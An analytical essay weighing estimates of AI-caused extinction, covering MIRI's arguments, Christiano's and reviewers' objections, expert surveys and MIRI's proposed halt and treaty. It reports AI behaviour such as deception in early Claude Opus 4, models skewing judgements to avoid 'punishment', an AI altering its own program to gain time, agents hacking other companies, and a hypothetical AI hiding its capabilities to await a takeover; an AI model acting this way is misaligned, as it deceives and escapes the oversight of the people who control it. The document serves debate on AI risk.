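A user of the Effective Altruism Forum calls the mistake that Soares wondered about the "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many ways for an event to happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each, which makes the total much too high. For example, if 20 independent dangers each have a 2% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 33%. Someone who gave each of them 5%, which sounds just as modest, would get 64%. The user noted that people seldom do the calculation openly, and instead say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the overestimate unstated.

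A dialogue on LessWrong challenges Yudkowsky's example of two dozen things that change between the last harmless AI and the first dangerous one. Its pessimist, Doomimir, says people cannot get so many things right on the first try. Simplicia, the sceptic, asks how he knows this is a fair way to divide the problem. If the true chance of success is 90%, each of the 24 parts needs a probability of about 99.6% for the product to equal 90%. Someone who gives each part 95% would calculate a 29% chance of success.

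Simplicia adds that the same reasoning would have shown that nobody could build a program that makes attractive pictures, yet such programs exist. They have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right, and a pessimist could have called each a separate chance to fail. But a network that learns one of these has usually learned much of what it needs for the others. Doomimir calls the question stupid and does not answer it.

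One reader answered that nobody got image generation right on the first try. The early programs were terrible, and developers could improve them gradually because bad pictures did no harm. This is a good reason to expect alignment to be harder than image generation, but it does not show that the 24 problems are separate. They might have a common solution even if people get only one chance to apply it.

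Another commenter more usefully suggested looking at how a development team has dealt with earlier problems. If the team noticed and fixed each problem only after it appeared, that is a reason to doubt that it will foresee the next one. If it regularly prevented problems, people can be more hopeful about the problem that matters. It is also mildly encouraging if the system has no such problems when the stakes are low.

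By this standard, Anthropic's record with the deception in early versions of Claude Opus 4 is mixed. The company removed most of the deception before release, which shows that it can fix problems it has found. That skill is valuable as long as mistakes are survivable. The removal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would have anticipated the deception before seeing it.

There is also an argument for starting from what survival requires. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report thought its premises led readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity. The reviewer wanted them to ask how likely the world was to reach a stable state in which no developer would release such a system, because readers might otherwise overlook how many developers there are. Carlsmith agreed that this state was important but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would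 bring in misuse, other disasters and much else. The reviewer put the probability of Carlsmith's six premises at 30%, so someone can share this part of Soares's outlook without coming close to his estimate.

In 2017 Yudkowsky gave an especially strict list of six respects in which an AGI project had to be adequate. As Bensinger understands him, a project adequate in all six would have a real chance of success, and one that fell short in any would have almost none. If that is correct, multiplying the probabilities is appropriate and survival is very unlikely. But this view assumes that excellence in one respect cannot make up for weakness in another, whereas Soares expected some trade-offs of this kind.

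### Removing one claim at a time

Recalculating the estimate as if each claim in turn were false helps show which claims matter most. The model with three requirements, which starts with a 95% chance of ruin, is good enough for a rough test. Suppose that if a claim is false, every requirement that depended on it becomes easy, so that humanity meets it 90% of the time in either kind of world. The chance of ruin is then 93% if one requirement becomes easy, 86% if two do, and 27% if all three do. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends mostly on how many requirements a claim supports.

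Someone can reject the claim that alignment generalises worse than ability in two ways. They might think that alignment is achievable with effort, but that careless developers will not make the effort. Alignment is then easier to solve, but the world still needs a cautious leader with enough time and a well-run organisation, so the estimate hardly changes. Or they might think that ordinary training will produce AI that behaves well in new situations, even without much care. Nearly everything on Soares's list then matters less. An organisation does not have to distinguish real solutions from fake ones if the usual method works, and a leak to a careless competitor only produces another aligned AI. All three requirements become easy, and the estimate falls to 27%.

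One LessWrong writer who expects alignment to be hard tried out the second position by imagining that Claude kept getting smarter, lost its remaining oddities, and would care about a user's long-term interests if told to. This made much of the more optimistic work on language models easier for the writer to understand. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would put the chance of catastrophe at about 99% if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, though he says Yudkowsky does not endorse that number. Anyone who gives such a figure is already assuming that ordinary methods will not be enough.

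**There is only one critical try.** Such a try is bound to come if anyone builds a dangerous enough AI, but the claim that lessons from weaker systems will not be good enough for it can be false. If those lessons are good enough, alignment becomes easier to solve and organisations can practise recognising warning signs. Those are two requirements, which gives 86%, though companies could still ignore the lessons.

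Clara Collier, who had criticised the 2025 book, wrote in a reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's scenario makes sense only with a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She withdrew a more extreme version of this objection. Harms says the speed of the transition is not essential to the book's core argument. They may both be right, since slow progress makes failure on the first critical try less likely, but there would still be a first critical try.

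**Time is short.** The answer depends on how much extra time humanity gets. Bensinger does not expect twenty years to be enough, which suggests that they would make at most one requirement easy. But a century or two would make him and Yudkowsky far more hopeful. At least six of Soares's 16 items, spread over all three groups, mention time. A very long delay might therefore reduce the estimate about as much as finding out that ordinary training works.

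**Humanity is not competent enough.** If the world is certain to be competent, the chance of ruin in the model falls from 95% to 49%. Soares would expect a large drop, but a competent world can still fail at a hard problem. Bensinger thought that even if governments adopted the drastic measures Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, humanity would probably still be in enormous danger, with perhaps a double-digit chance of success.

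| What turns out to be true | Chance of ruin in the model |
|---|---|
| All of MIRI's claims | 95% |
| Alignment is achievable, but only with effort | 93% |
| Humanity gets about twenty more years | 93% |
| Lessons from weak AI carry over | 86% |
| The world is certain to be competent | 49% |
| Ordinary training aligns AI | 27% |
| Humanity gets a century or more | 27% |

Every danger on the list also depends on the assumption that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. A commenter complained that Soares had not stated this premise, and Lawfare counts it among three questions that his book with Yudkowsky leaves open. If a misaligned AI had an even chance of winning, the 95% would fall to about 47%, even with the other claims unchanged. Fewer people dispute this premise for a very powerful AI, and Christiano accepts it, but the estimate depends on it as much as on any of the others.

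Most of the 16 requirements matter only if ordinary training fails to align AI, people have little time to find something better, and a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. They are therefore not 16 independent reasons for pessimism. Soares could be wrong about leaks or government interference and keep nearly the same estimate, but he would have to lower it substantially if he were wrong about any of those three claims.

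Merely doubting them also lowers the estimate. Suppose someone is 85% sure that ordinary training will not align AI, which is how sure Soares was of the difficulty he discussed with Karnofsky. In the model, their chance of ruin is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 27%, or about 85%. With Karnofsky's 70%, it is about 74%. To get back to 90%, the person who is 85% sure would have to think ruin about 63% likely even if ordinary training worked. Few of the dangers on Soares's list would then be that deadly, and he had left out misuse, which would probably be the main danger.

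## Is near-certainty justified when so much is unknown?

A reader who finds no flaw in any of MIRI's claims can still doubt the argument as a whole. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can check the reasoning against an example, and people who reason at length about something new often make mistakes they can't see. This doubt is called model uncertainty, and it limits how confident anyone should be in the conclusion.

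Suppose the argument would make ruin 99% likely if it were sound. That is roughly what Harms guesses Yudkowsky would say about a strong superintelligence built without a breakthrough in alignment. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the argument is wrong somewhere important, and that ruin would be 20% likely in that case. The overall probability is

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.20 ≈ 75%.

A 75% chance of ruin would still be an emergency, but the odds would be 3 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. The inputs are invented, and the result depends on how likely the argument is to contain a serious mistake and how dangerous the world would be if it did.

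| Chance that the argument is wrong | Total if ruin is then 20% likely | Total if ruin is then 50% likely | Total if ruin is then 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| 30% | 75% | 84% | 93% |

The objection applies to optimists too. If the blogger who arrived at 2.6% allowed a 30% chance that his reasoning was wrong, and thought ruin 50% likely in that case, his estimate would rise to about 17%. He had written that the future is hard to predict and that this counts against extreme confidence in either direction. Harms replied that the blogger was still far more confident of a good outcome than several people he respected.

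MIRI's argument could be wrong in some obvious places. Lawfare calls the 2025 book's thesis unproven because Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Someone who was 95% sure of MIRI's answer to each question, assuming the earlier answers were right, would be only 86% sure that all three were right.

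### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky addressed a version of this objection in his "death with dignity" post of April 2022. He expected to be wrong about many things, but he did not expect his mistakes to make the problem easier. He wrote that when people are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than flying exactly where they wanted on the first try with half the expected fuel.

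This is a good warning to anyone designing a safe AI, because most mistakes in a difficult design make it worse. But the objection is about mistakes in the argument that every design will fail. If that argument gives a 99% chance of ruin, correcting a mistake in it can raise the estimate by at most one percentage point but can lower it by dozens.

The rocket comparison is therefore best read as a reason to expect ruin even if MIRI's argument is wrong, which moves a person towards the right of the table. How far they should move depends on whether AI is like rocketry. Some surprises in machine learning may be helpful. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that developers could not train powerful systems by imitating human thought, because too much of it is hidden. In 2022 Christiano thought five years of progress in language models had brought the chance that such training would be competitive closer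 to 50%. An AI that reasoned in recognisably human steps would probably be easier to supervise.

MIRI's staff also reject the idea that ignorance about an AI's goals should lead to a middling estimate. Harms's reply to the blogger includes an example from the book's online material, in which developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to want smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and would most likely want a mixture of such things. All of these motives would get the barn painted, but few would lead to anything good if the AI became much more capable. On this view, safety is the unusual outcome, so the burden of proof is on the people who expect it.

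The example shows that an AI that behaves well in training could have many different motives, but not how often training produces dangerous ones. We can't work that out from the number of possible motives. People can also argue from ignorance to the opposite conclusion. A sceptic commenting on *The basic argument for AI safety* says that people are very unlikely to develop superintelligence in any given decade, because there are so many decades in which they could. That argument leaves out how fast AI is improving, just as the list of motives leaves out how developers train it.

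There is a better case for putting the burden of proof on developers. Anyone who wants to run a system that might kill everybody should have to show that it is safe. But this rule about who may take a risk would be just as reasonable if the chance of ruin were 20%, so it can't establish that the chance is 99%.

Harms traces the high estimates to years of failed searching. He adds that critics know almost nothing about the experiences that made Yudkowsky and Soares so pessimistic, and that calling the two overconfident is a comment on them, not the danger. He is right that the danger could be real even if they had poor reasons for being so confident. Their confidence is still worth testing, and the failed searches can be weighed as evidence.

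Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that alignment is too hard to solve in time. If it is too hard, a small institute will certainly fail. If it is not, the institute might still fail because it is small or because it tried the wrong things. If the chance of failing for those reasons is 90%, the institute's failure should raise the researcher's estimate only to about 53%. If the chance is 20%, the estimate should rise to 83%. For the estimate to reach 99%, the chance would have to be only about 1%. Christiano's low opinion of how MIRI would do on the problems that established fields solve implies a chance near 90%, and Soares himself did not know how much to blame MIRI's execution for the failure of its 2017 programme.

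Yudkowsky and Soares also spent years studying other people's proposals and thought many of them had the same gap. This is stronger evidence than the failure of their own projects, provided they judged the proposals correctly. Christiano doubts that they did. He complains that Yudkowsky often objects to one way of carrying out a programme, when future researchers will be free to choose another.

### How much Christiano accepted

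Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees that there is a good chance powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He doubts that any warning beforehand will convince everyone. Once AI has a large effect on the world, he expects it to transform the world beyond recognition within years, perhaps months. In 2019 he thought there was an even chance that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, but the response to COVID made him less hopeful.

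He also thinks many alignment research projects do not address the main difficulties because people choose problems they can make progress on, and he sees no current plan that is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He says his own group's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. He was aware of these problems when he rejected near-certainty.

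Most of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky are about what happens before the first critical try. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that conceals how capable it is and waits for a chance to act. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that gradient descent will weed out systems that hold back. He argues that by the time one system can design nanotechnology, people will have seen earlier ones do slightly less impressive things. This is a good reason to expect warning of an AI's abilities, but less reason to expect warning of its aims, since an AI could do its best work in training and still have goals that its developers would not like.

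He also rejects the idea of a threshold at which AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expects AI to improve AI the way human researchers do, a little at first and then more. Systems that can suggest ideas and find flaws in them would help with alignment well before they became catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that when AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

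Christiano accepts that AI help with alignment research does not solve the problem, because AI would also speed up the development of dangerous systems. If AI made both kinds of research ten times as fast, researchers would do as much alignment work as before for each advance in ability, but they would have a tenth of the time to do it, and governments would not think ten times as fast. He argues that Yudkowsky cannot count faster AI research as a danger and leave out faster safety research.

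Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether people could use AI systems to check one another. Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of saving the world to also be very good at manipulating people, which would make staging debates between AIs pointless. Christiano thinks AI could surpass people at research before it surpasses them at persuasion, because developers will train it mainly for research and give it tools for that purpose. Yudkowsky also expects AIs to make reliable bargains after reading each other's code. Christiano expects early systems to be too messy for that, so they would have to judge each other by their behaviour, as people do. Meanwhile, developers could train one AI to find faults in another's proposals, relying on the training to make it a good critic rather than on its wanting to help.

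He thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but makes confident assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". For example, he agrees that interpretability is hard and that many people are too hopeful about it, and says he might have sympathised if Yudkowsky had been moderately confident that it would fail. He also thinks Yudkowsky readily assumes that a future AI will find some way to cause trouble that nobody has thought of, but gives far less weight to the chance that future researchers will find some way to prevent it.

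Christiano argued that if the past twenty years really support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict developments in AI better than people who don't share them. To test this, Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose. He thought Yudkowsky's record so far was hard to assess because so many of his claims concern a stage of AI development that has not arrived yet. He did mention two misses, which were that Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and had expected AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

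A researcher who had debated Yudkowsky agreed in the comments. Yudkowsky had told this researcher many times that he found his ideas hard to explain. The researcher thought that anyone who understood them well enough to justify such confidence would have found them easier to explain. Another commenter had privately written a list of objections that overlapped a good deal with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and wondered whether people had been waiting for Christiano to speak first.

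Christiano states most of the disagreements on his list without arguing for them, a weakness he admits. The list therefore doesn't prove that alignment will go well, but he doesn't need to prove that. Yudkowsky's estimate requires nearly all of these questions to have the pessimistic answer. Christiano mostly claims that nobody knows the answers yet, and showing that a question is open takes much less evidence than settling it.

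### Reviewers of the 2025 book

Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took a similar position three years later. The philosopher Will MacAskill explained his in a comment on Bensinger's post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and says he gave a range of 1% to 10% on a podcast, depending on what exactly the question means. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, it will produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a much larger acceleration a 10% to 20% chance.

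The main dispute in that discussion is whether safety work will be enough. Bensinger had explained that MIRI considers present research relevant to superintelligence but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of that. By the time it matters, researchers may have help from AI close to the human level, and they may have gained time by restraining a misaligned AI or making deals with one. He saw no argument that all of this together would not be enough.

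Another commenter asked, conversely, why anyone should be confident that the work would be sufficient. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects everything to be fine, but MacAskill doesn't, since his range goes up to 40%. Near-certainty either way requires strong evidence.

Shlegeris, who is more worried than MacAskill, made a related criticism. He wrote that when someone says things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often take them to mean they have a plan that guarantees success. In the same exchange, Bensinger said MIRI cared far more about agreement that AI companies are reckless and that a slowdown may be needed than about whether the risk was 20% to 50% or much higher. Shlegeris replied that the book nevertheless emphasised the stronger claim that present trends are overwhelmingly likely to end with AI killing everyone, a claim he thought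 it failed to justify.

The blogger Scott Alexander, another of the book's friendly critics, calls himself a "boring moderate" because he puts the chance that AI will kill everyone below 25%, according to UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025). UnHerd attributes part of the difference to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that an AI could go from harmless to dangerous within hours. Collier's review, Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, notes that Alexander and another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, recommend the book to general readers although both are much less certain of its main premise. She writes that AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they disagree more about whether everyone would die.

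Because of that distinction, someone can be nearly certain of ruin but much less certain of extinction. If they thought a takeover 90% likely, and extinction 70% likely after a takeover, they would put extinction at 63%. Their estimate of ruin could still be 90%, because ruin also includes a permanent loss of control, but the claim in the book's title is that everyone dies.

Other reviewers reject the argument at an earlier step. *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty AI determined to destroy humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that it makes sense to predict an AI's behaviour by treating it as if it wanted things, as we can with the chess program Stockfish. A critic therefore has to show that this method of prediction fails, not just that computers have no inner wishes.

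### Gowers's assessment

Fields medalist Timothy Gowers used to rely on the same objection. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. The recording never came out. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) guesses that this was because he had offered little more than "layer-1 arguments", the ones that occur to people when they first think about the subject. These arguments have standard answers, and he now thinks anyone who dismisses the danger needs a reply to those answers.

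He returned to the question after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, which another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, had founded. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than reviews had led him to expect. He then divided the problem into three parts:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | W and K).

Here W means that AI has wants, K that it wants to kill us, and A that it is able to do so. Gowers puts the probability of W at practically 100%. By "wants" he means only outward behaviour that can reasonably be described as pursuing an aim. He thinks incidents involving recent AI systems have shown beyond reasonable doubt that such systems can have potentially damaging aims that nobody intended.

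Gowers calls the second probability medium and expects his estimate to rise if he thinks about it more. Yudkowsky and Soares put it close to 100%, because an AI could develop many different wants, a good share of them would take resources to satisfy, and people would be in the way. Gowers offers four counterarguments, which he describes as slightly desperate. Intelligent systems that have to cooperate might develop something like morality. An AI might hesitate to build a more capable successor, since it would face an alignment problem of its own. It might decide that its strangest wants were silly and get rid of them. Or it might be content with roughly the resources people have already built.

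Gowers sees difficulties with his four arguments. Powerful societies have often treated weak ones very badly, which gives little reason to think that morality restrains anyone who has no equal. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer that a superintelligence would solve its own alignment problem before building a successor. Gowers notes that each argument begins with "maybe" or "perhaps", so together they can lower the probability of catastrophe to medium but not to tiny.

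He is least sure of the third probability. AI can already hack and get people to do things for it, and robots and drones would give it more ways to act, but killing everybody still sounds hard to him. He thinks AI is more likely to do enough damage to make society collapse, which he would mind for many of the same reasons.

If the first probability were 100% and the other two were 50% each, for example, the combined probability would be 25%. For it to reach 90%, the other two would have to average about 95%. Gowers doesn't give a combined figure, but says he can't tell whether his P(doom) is tiny, medium or close to 1, and finds this worrying in itself. Someone who doesn't know which estimate is right can still have an estimate to act on, though. If they thought the correct figure was equally likely to be 1%, 50% or 99%, they would have to act as if the chance of ruin were 50%.

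Gowers concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares have not fully made their case that an AI would come to want something that led to our deaths, and that their opponents have not made theirs either. His view is useful because he had no position to defend and changed his mind about one part of the argument without accepting the rest. He says he is not an expert.

### What experts and forecasters say

In an October 2026 essay in *TIME*, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, used similar reasoning to put the chance that superintelligent AI will kill all humans at roughly 50% (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). He did not claim the figure was precise, and he gave it because several of the most basic debates about AI and its safety remain unresolved. He does not expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. Irving takes the danger as seriously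 as MIRI does, but his doubts lead him to even odds rather than near-certainty.

Other specialists' estimates vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher. MIRI quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. Hinton said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. He also said, in April 2024, that he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50%, but he gave no time span.

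In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least about 24%. A substantial minority were therefore very worried, but even the average for the more pessimistic half could be far below MIRI's estimates.

The survey is three years old, and AI has improved a lot since then. Its respondents were also experts in building AI, not necessarily in forecasting its effects. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes this objection to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold thinks the public will still take a number from a company's head of alignment as an expert measurement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable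 to inform policy* goes further and rejects such estimates as a guide for governments.

These criticisms apply to low estimates as much as to high ones. If nobody can forecast this kind of event, the survey's 5% is no better founded than Soares's 90%, and averaging many poor estimates does not necessarily produce a good one. Although the surveys can't show that MIRI is wrong, they do show that many people who know the technology well have seen the same public evidence and not found it decisive. To justify near-certainty, MIRI's leaders need better evidence or better reasoning than those people have.

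### What present models show

Harms and the blogger whose estimate he disputed also disagreed about the evidence from current AI systems. The blogger argued that if ordinary training led to catastrophic misalignment, today's models should already be seriously considering a takeover in their written reasoning, and they do not seem to be. Harms argued that an AI gains nothing in training from thinking about world domination, and he thought current models were too focused on the user's request to come up with the idea themselves. He expected the first such thoughts to sound harmless, for instance that the AI should extend its reach to help all of humanity instead of one user.

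A 2026 Anthropic experiment bears on whether models act with consequences in mind. According to *Book Review*, models judged some work positively about 74% of the time. When they were told that positive judgements would lead to "punishment", the rate fell to 3%, even though the work was identical and the models had no memory of the first exercise. The reviewer, who had been sceptical of Yudkowsky and Soares, called this a gesture towards having a goal and became somewhat more inclined to believe them.

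MIRI's supporters can point out that the models gave up accurate judgement to avoid a bad outcome for themselves, the kind of habit that would be dangerous in a more capable system. A sceptic can answer that the models were responding to a threat in their instructions and show no sign of pursuing anything once the threat is gone. The finding is evidence against the view that AI has nothing resembling preferences, but it is weak evidence about whether those preferences would lead a superintelligence to kill anyone.

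### What would change MIRI's mind

Soares thinks his argument could be overturned if humanity became much more competent about AGI. Bensinger's hopes rest on a very long delay or on a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination. Yudkowsky became more hopeful when chips turned out to be easier to control than he had thought.

These conditions concern time, politics and scientific understanding, not good behaviour by AI models. Harms says he would not believe a model was aligned even if tests of its reasoning and behaviour found nothing wrong, because human values are complex and an AI could easily get them slightly wrong. He also notes that smarter AIs are harder to fool with tests.

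Harms cites the hostile behaviour of several chatbots, and an AI that altered its own program to give itself more time, as signs of the danger. If bad behaviour is evidence for his view, its absence must be at least some evidence against it. Suppose someone is 95% sure that ordinary training will fail. They think there is a 90% chance of seeing clear misconduct in current models if it will fail, and a 60% chance if it will work. Seeing misconduct should raise their confidence from 95% to about 97%, and seeing none should lower it to about 83%.

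The two changes are unequal because the person expected misconduct, so seeing it barely changes their estimate. Someone could dismiss good behaviour by arguing that weak models would behave well in either case, but then the bad behaviour of weak models is also poor evidence. The failures of 2025 and 2026 can do little to justify near-certainty for someone who already had it in 2022.

Soares's condition is easier to check than most of the others. People can see whether governments and companies understand the danger and act together before a disaster forces them to, and a treaty that held would be evidence that he had underestimated them. That would lower his unconditional estimate, but it would provide very little evidence about how hard alignment is, so the claim in the book's title would be unaffected.

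## How did the estimates lead to the call for a halt, and does the call depend on them?

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that one cautious developer would gain very little time by holding back. He thought that even if every powerful company and government held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, because weaker groups would eventually be able to build AGI. In the version of the essay that MIRI hosts, he made an exception only for the case where progress in both computer hardware and software comes to "complete severe halts" across the whole Earth.

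The exception requires halting progress in both chips and algorithms. Better chips would eventually let a small group afford computing power that only a large company could buy before, and better algorithms would reduce the amount it needs. In June 2022, Yudkowsky mentioned such a halt only in passing and did not suggest that anyone try it, but nine months later he publicly asked governments to do something very close to it.

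### The *TIME* article

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that six months was far too little. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach its level at the time, and he thought learning to build a superhuman AI that would not kill everyone could take at least half as long.

He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit over the years as algorithms improved. He might have exempted AI trained only on problems in biology, but he would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

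His views on enforcement caused the most argument. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wanted other countries to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war, and to be willing to bomb the data centre. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would reduce the risk of large training runs. He was describing a policy for governments to adopt in advance, and did not call for an attack at the time.

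Yudkowsky wrote in the article that he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the danger, often responded that maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of talking to people inside the industry.

### What had changed since 2022

MIRI gave its reasons in January 2024, in a strategy update by Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive. MIRI's first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the push for that agreement. Research came third, and Bourgon expected it to have a lower priority than the other two.

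Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a solution that used aligned AI, because the difficulties of a treaty were so obvious. He said MIRI reversed its view because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about politics since its public communication was having moderate success.

On the technical side, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible to them that somebody could build a deadly AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. On the political side, Yudkowsky's article had been *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon had also attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened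 by asking everyone for their P(doom).

Bourgon's technical evidence was about how little time might be left, and he did not say that alignment itself had turned out to be harder than MIRI thought. He gave no probabilities, so we have to infer how much each reason mattered. By 2022, MIRI's leaders had so little hope in a technical solution that it could hardly fall much further. Their political hope had been very low too, but it rose. Bourgon wrote that the situation looked a little less bleak than a year earlier, and attributed the new hope to the change in public conversation. This more hopeful view of politics therefore probably did the most to change MIRI's plans in 2023.

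The order of events supports this. In a later post, MIRI said it began retreating from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved into communications and governance in 2023. It began abandoning its old strategy because it was pessimistic about alignment, about two years before it became hopeful enough about politics to adopt a new one.

Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. One person at MIRI disagreed in the update. They thought MIRI could contribute more in the medium to long term through research, including technical work on safety standards. They also expected more from persuading AI companies and scientists than from substantial regulation within the next one to three years.

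By December 2024 MIRI was stating the conclusion more bluntly. It wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. The 2025 book brought the call for a halt to general readers.

MIRI's position did not soften in 2026. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* by listing that summer's incidents, in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies. They wrote that they needed "all hands on deck".

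### From the estimate to the halt

The reasoning that leads from MIRI's estimates to a halt can be written as a short calculation, although MIRI does not present it in this form. Humanity might survive because the world stops for long enough, or it might survive without stopping:

P(survival) = P(halt) × P(survival | halt) + P(no halt) × P(survival | no halt).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sufficient halt has a 5% chance of happening, and that humanity's chance of survival is 50% with one and 2% without. The overall chance of survival is then 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.4%. More than half of that comes from the halt, even though a halt is unlikely. An optimist who gives a halt the same 5% chance, but puts survival at 95% with one and 80% without, gets an overall chance of about 81%, and about a seventeenth of that comes from the halt.

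This shows where a pessimist's remaining hope lies, but it doesn't settle what the pessimist should work on. In the first example, doubling the chance of a halt adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of survival, while doubling the chance of surviving without one adds 1.9. These gains are close, so the choice depends on which chance is easier to double. MIRI's conclusion therefore depends on a claim about politics as well as one about alignment, and the events of 2023 persuaded MIRI of the political claim.

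The calculation also assumes that a halt would give humanity a decent chance afterwards, which is not obvious if alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks. According to the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would use the halt to make people smarter, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people. MIRI added that regulators might find it difficult to tell when AI had become safe enough for development to resume, but that they could judge progress on human enhancement more easily and mistakes would be less dangerous.

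Some readers of the update doubted this plan. One thought brain copying was many decades away. Another feared that even a kind person, given superhuman intelligence and run at high speed for what felt like millions of years, might destroy everyone by accident. If neither alignment nor enhancement succeeds, a halt delays catastrophe only while the halt lasts.

MIRI does not want the halt to last forever, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. It therefore needs an agreement that could last for decades and then end.

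### What the draft agreement would ban

MIRI put a first draft of a treaty on the book's website. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI explained that members of both houses of Congress had asked what legislation would help, and admitted that it was not an organisation of policy experts. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

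The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and there were about 30 by 2025. New models would therefore get less than a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. People could still use existing AI and develop narrow systems for tasks such as diagnosing diseases or driving cars.

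The agreement would also restrict research on more efficient chips, training spread over many locations, and methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider these unavoidable, citing an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

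At that rate, in about two and a half years, a result that now takes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take only one. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so a home computer could produce the same result one or two years later. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes or give up enforcing the halt. In the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the limit on training as algorithms improved, but a falling limit would eventually reach ordinary computers, so a halt that lasts for decades also has to slow the improvement of algorithms.

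### How governments would check compliance

Software is easy to hide, so the agreement relies mainly on controlling chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and informants. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.

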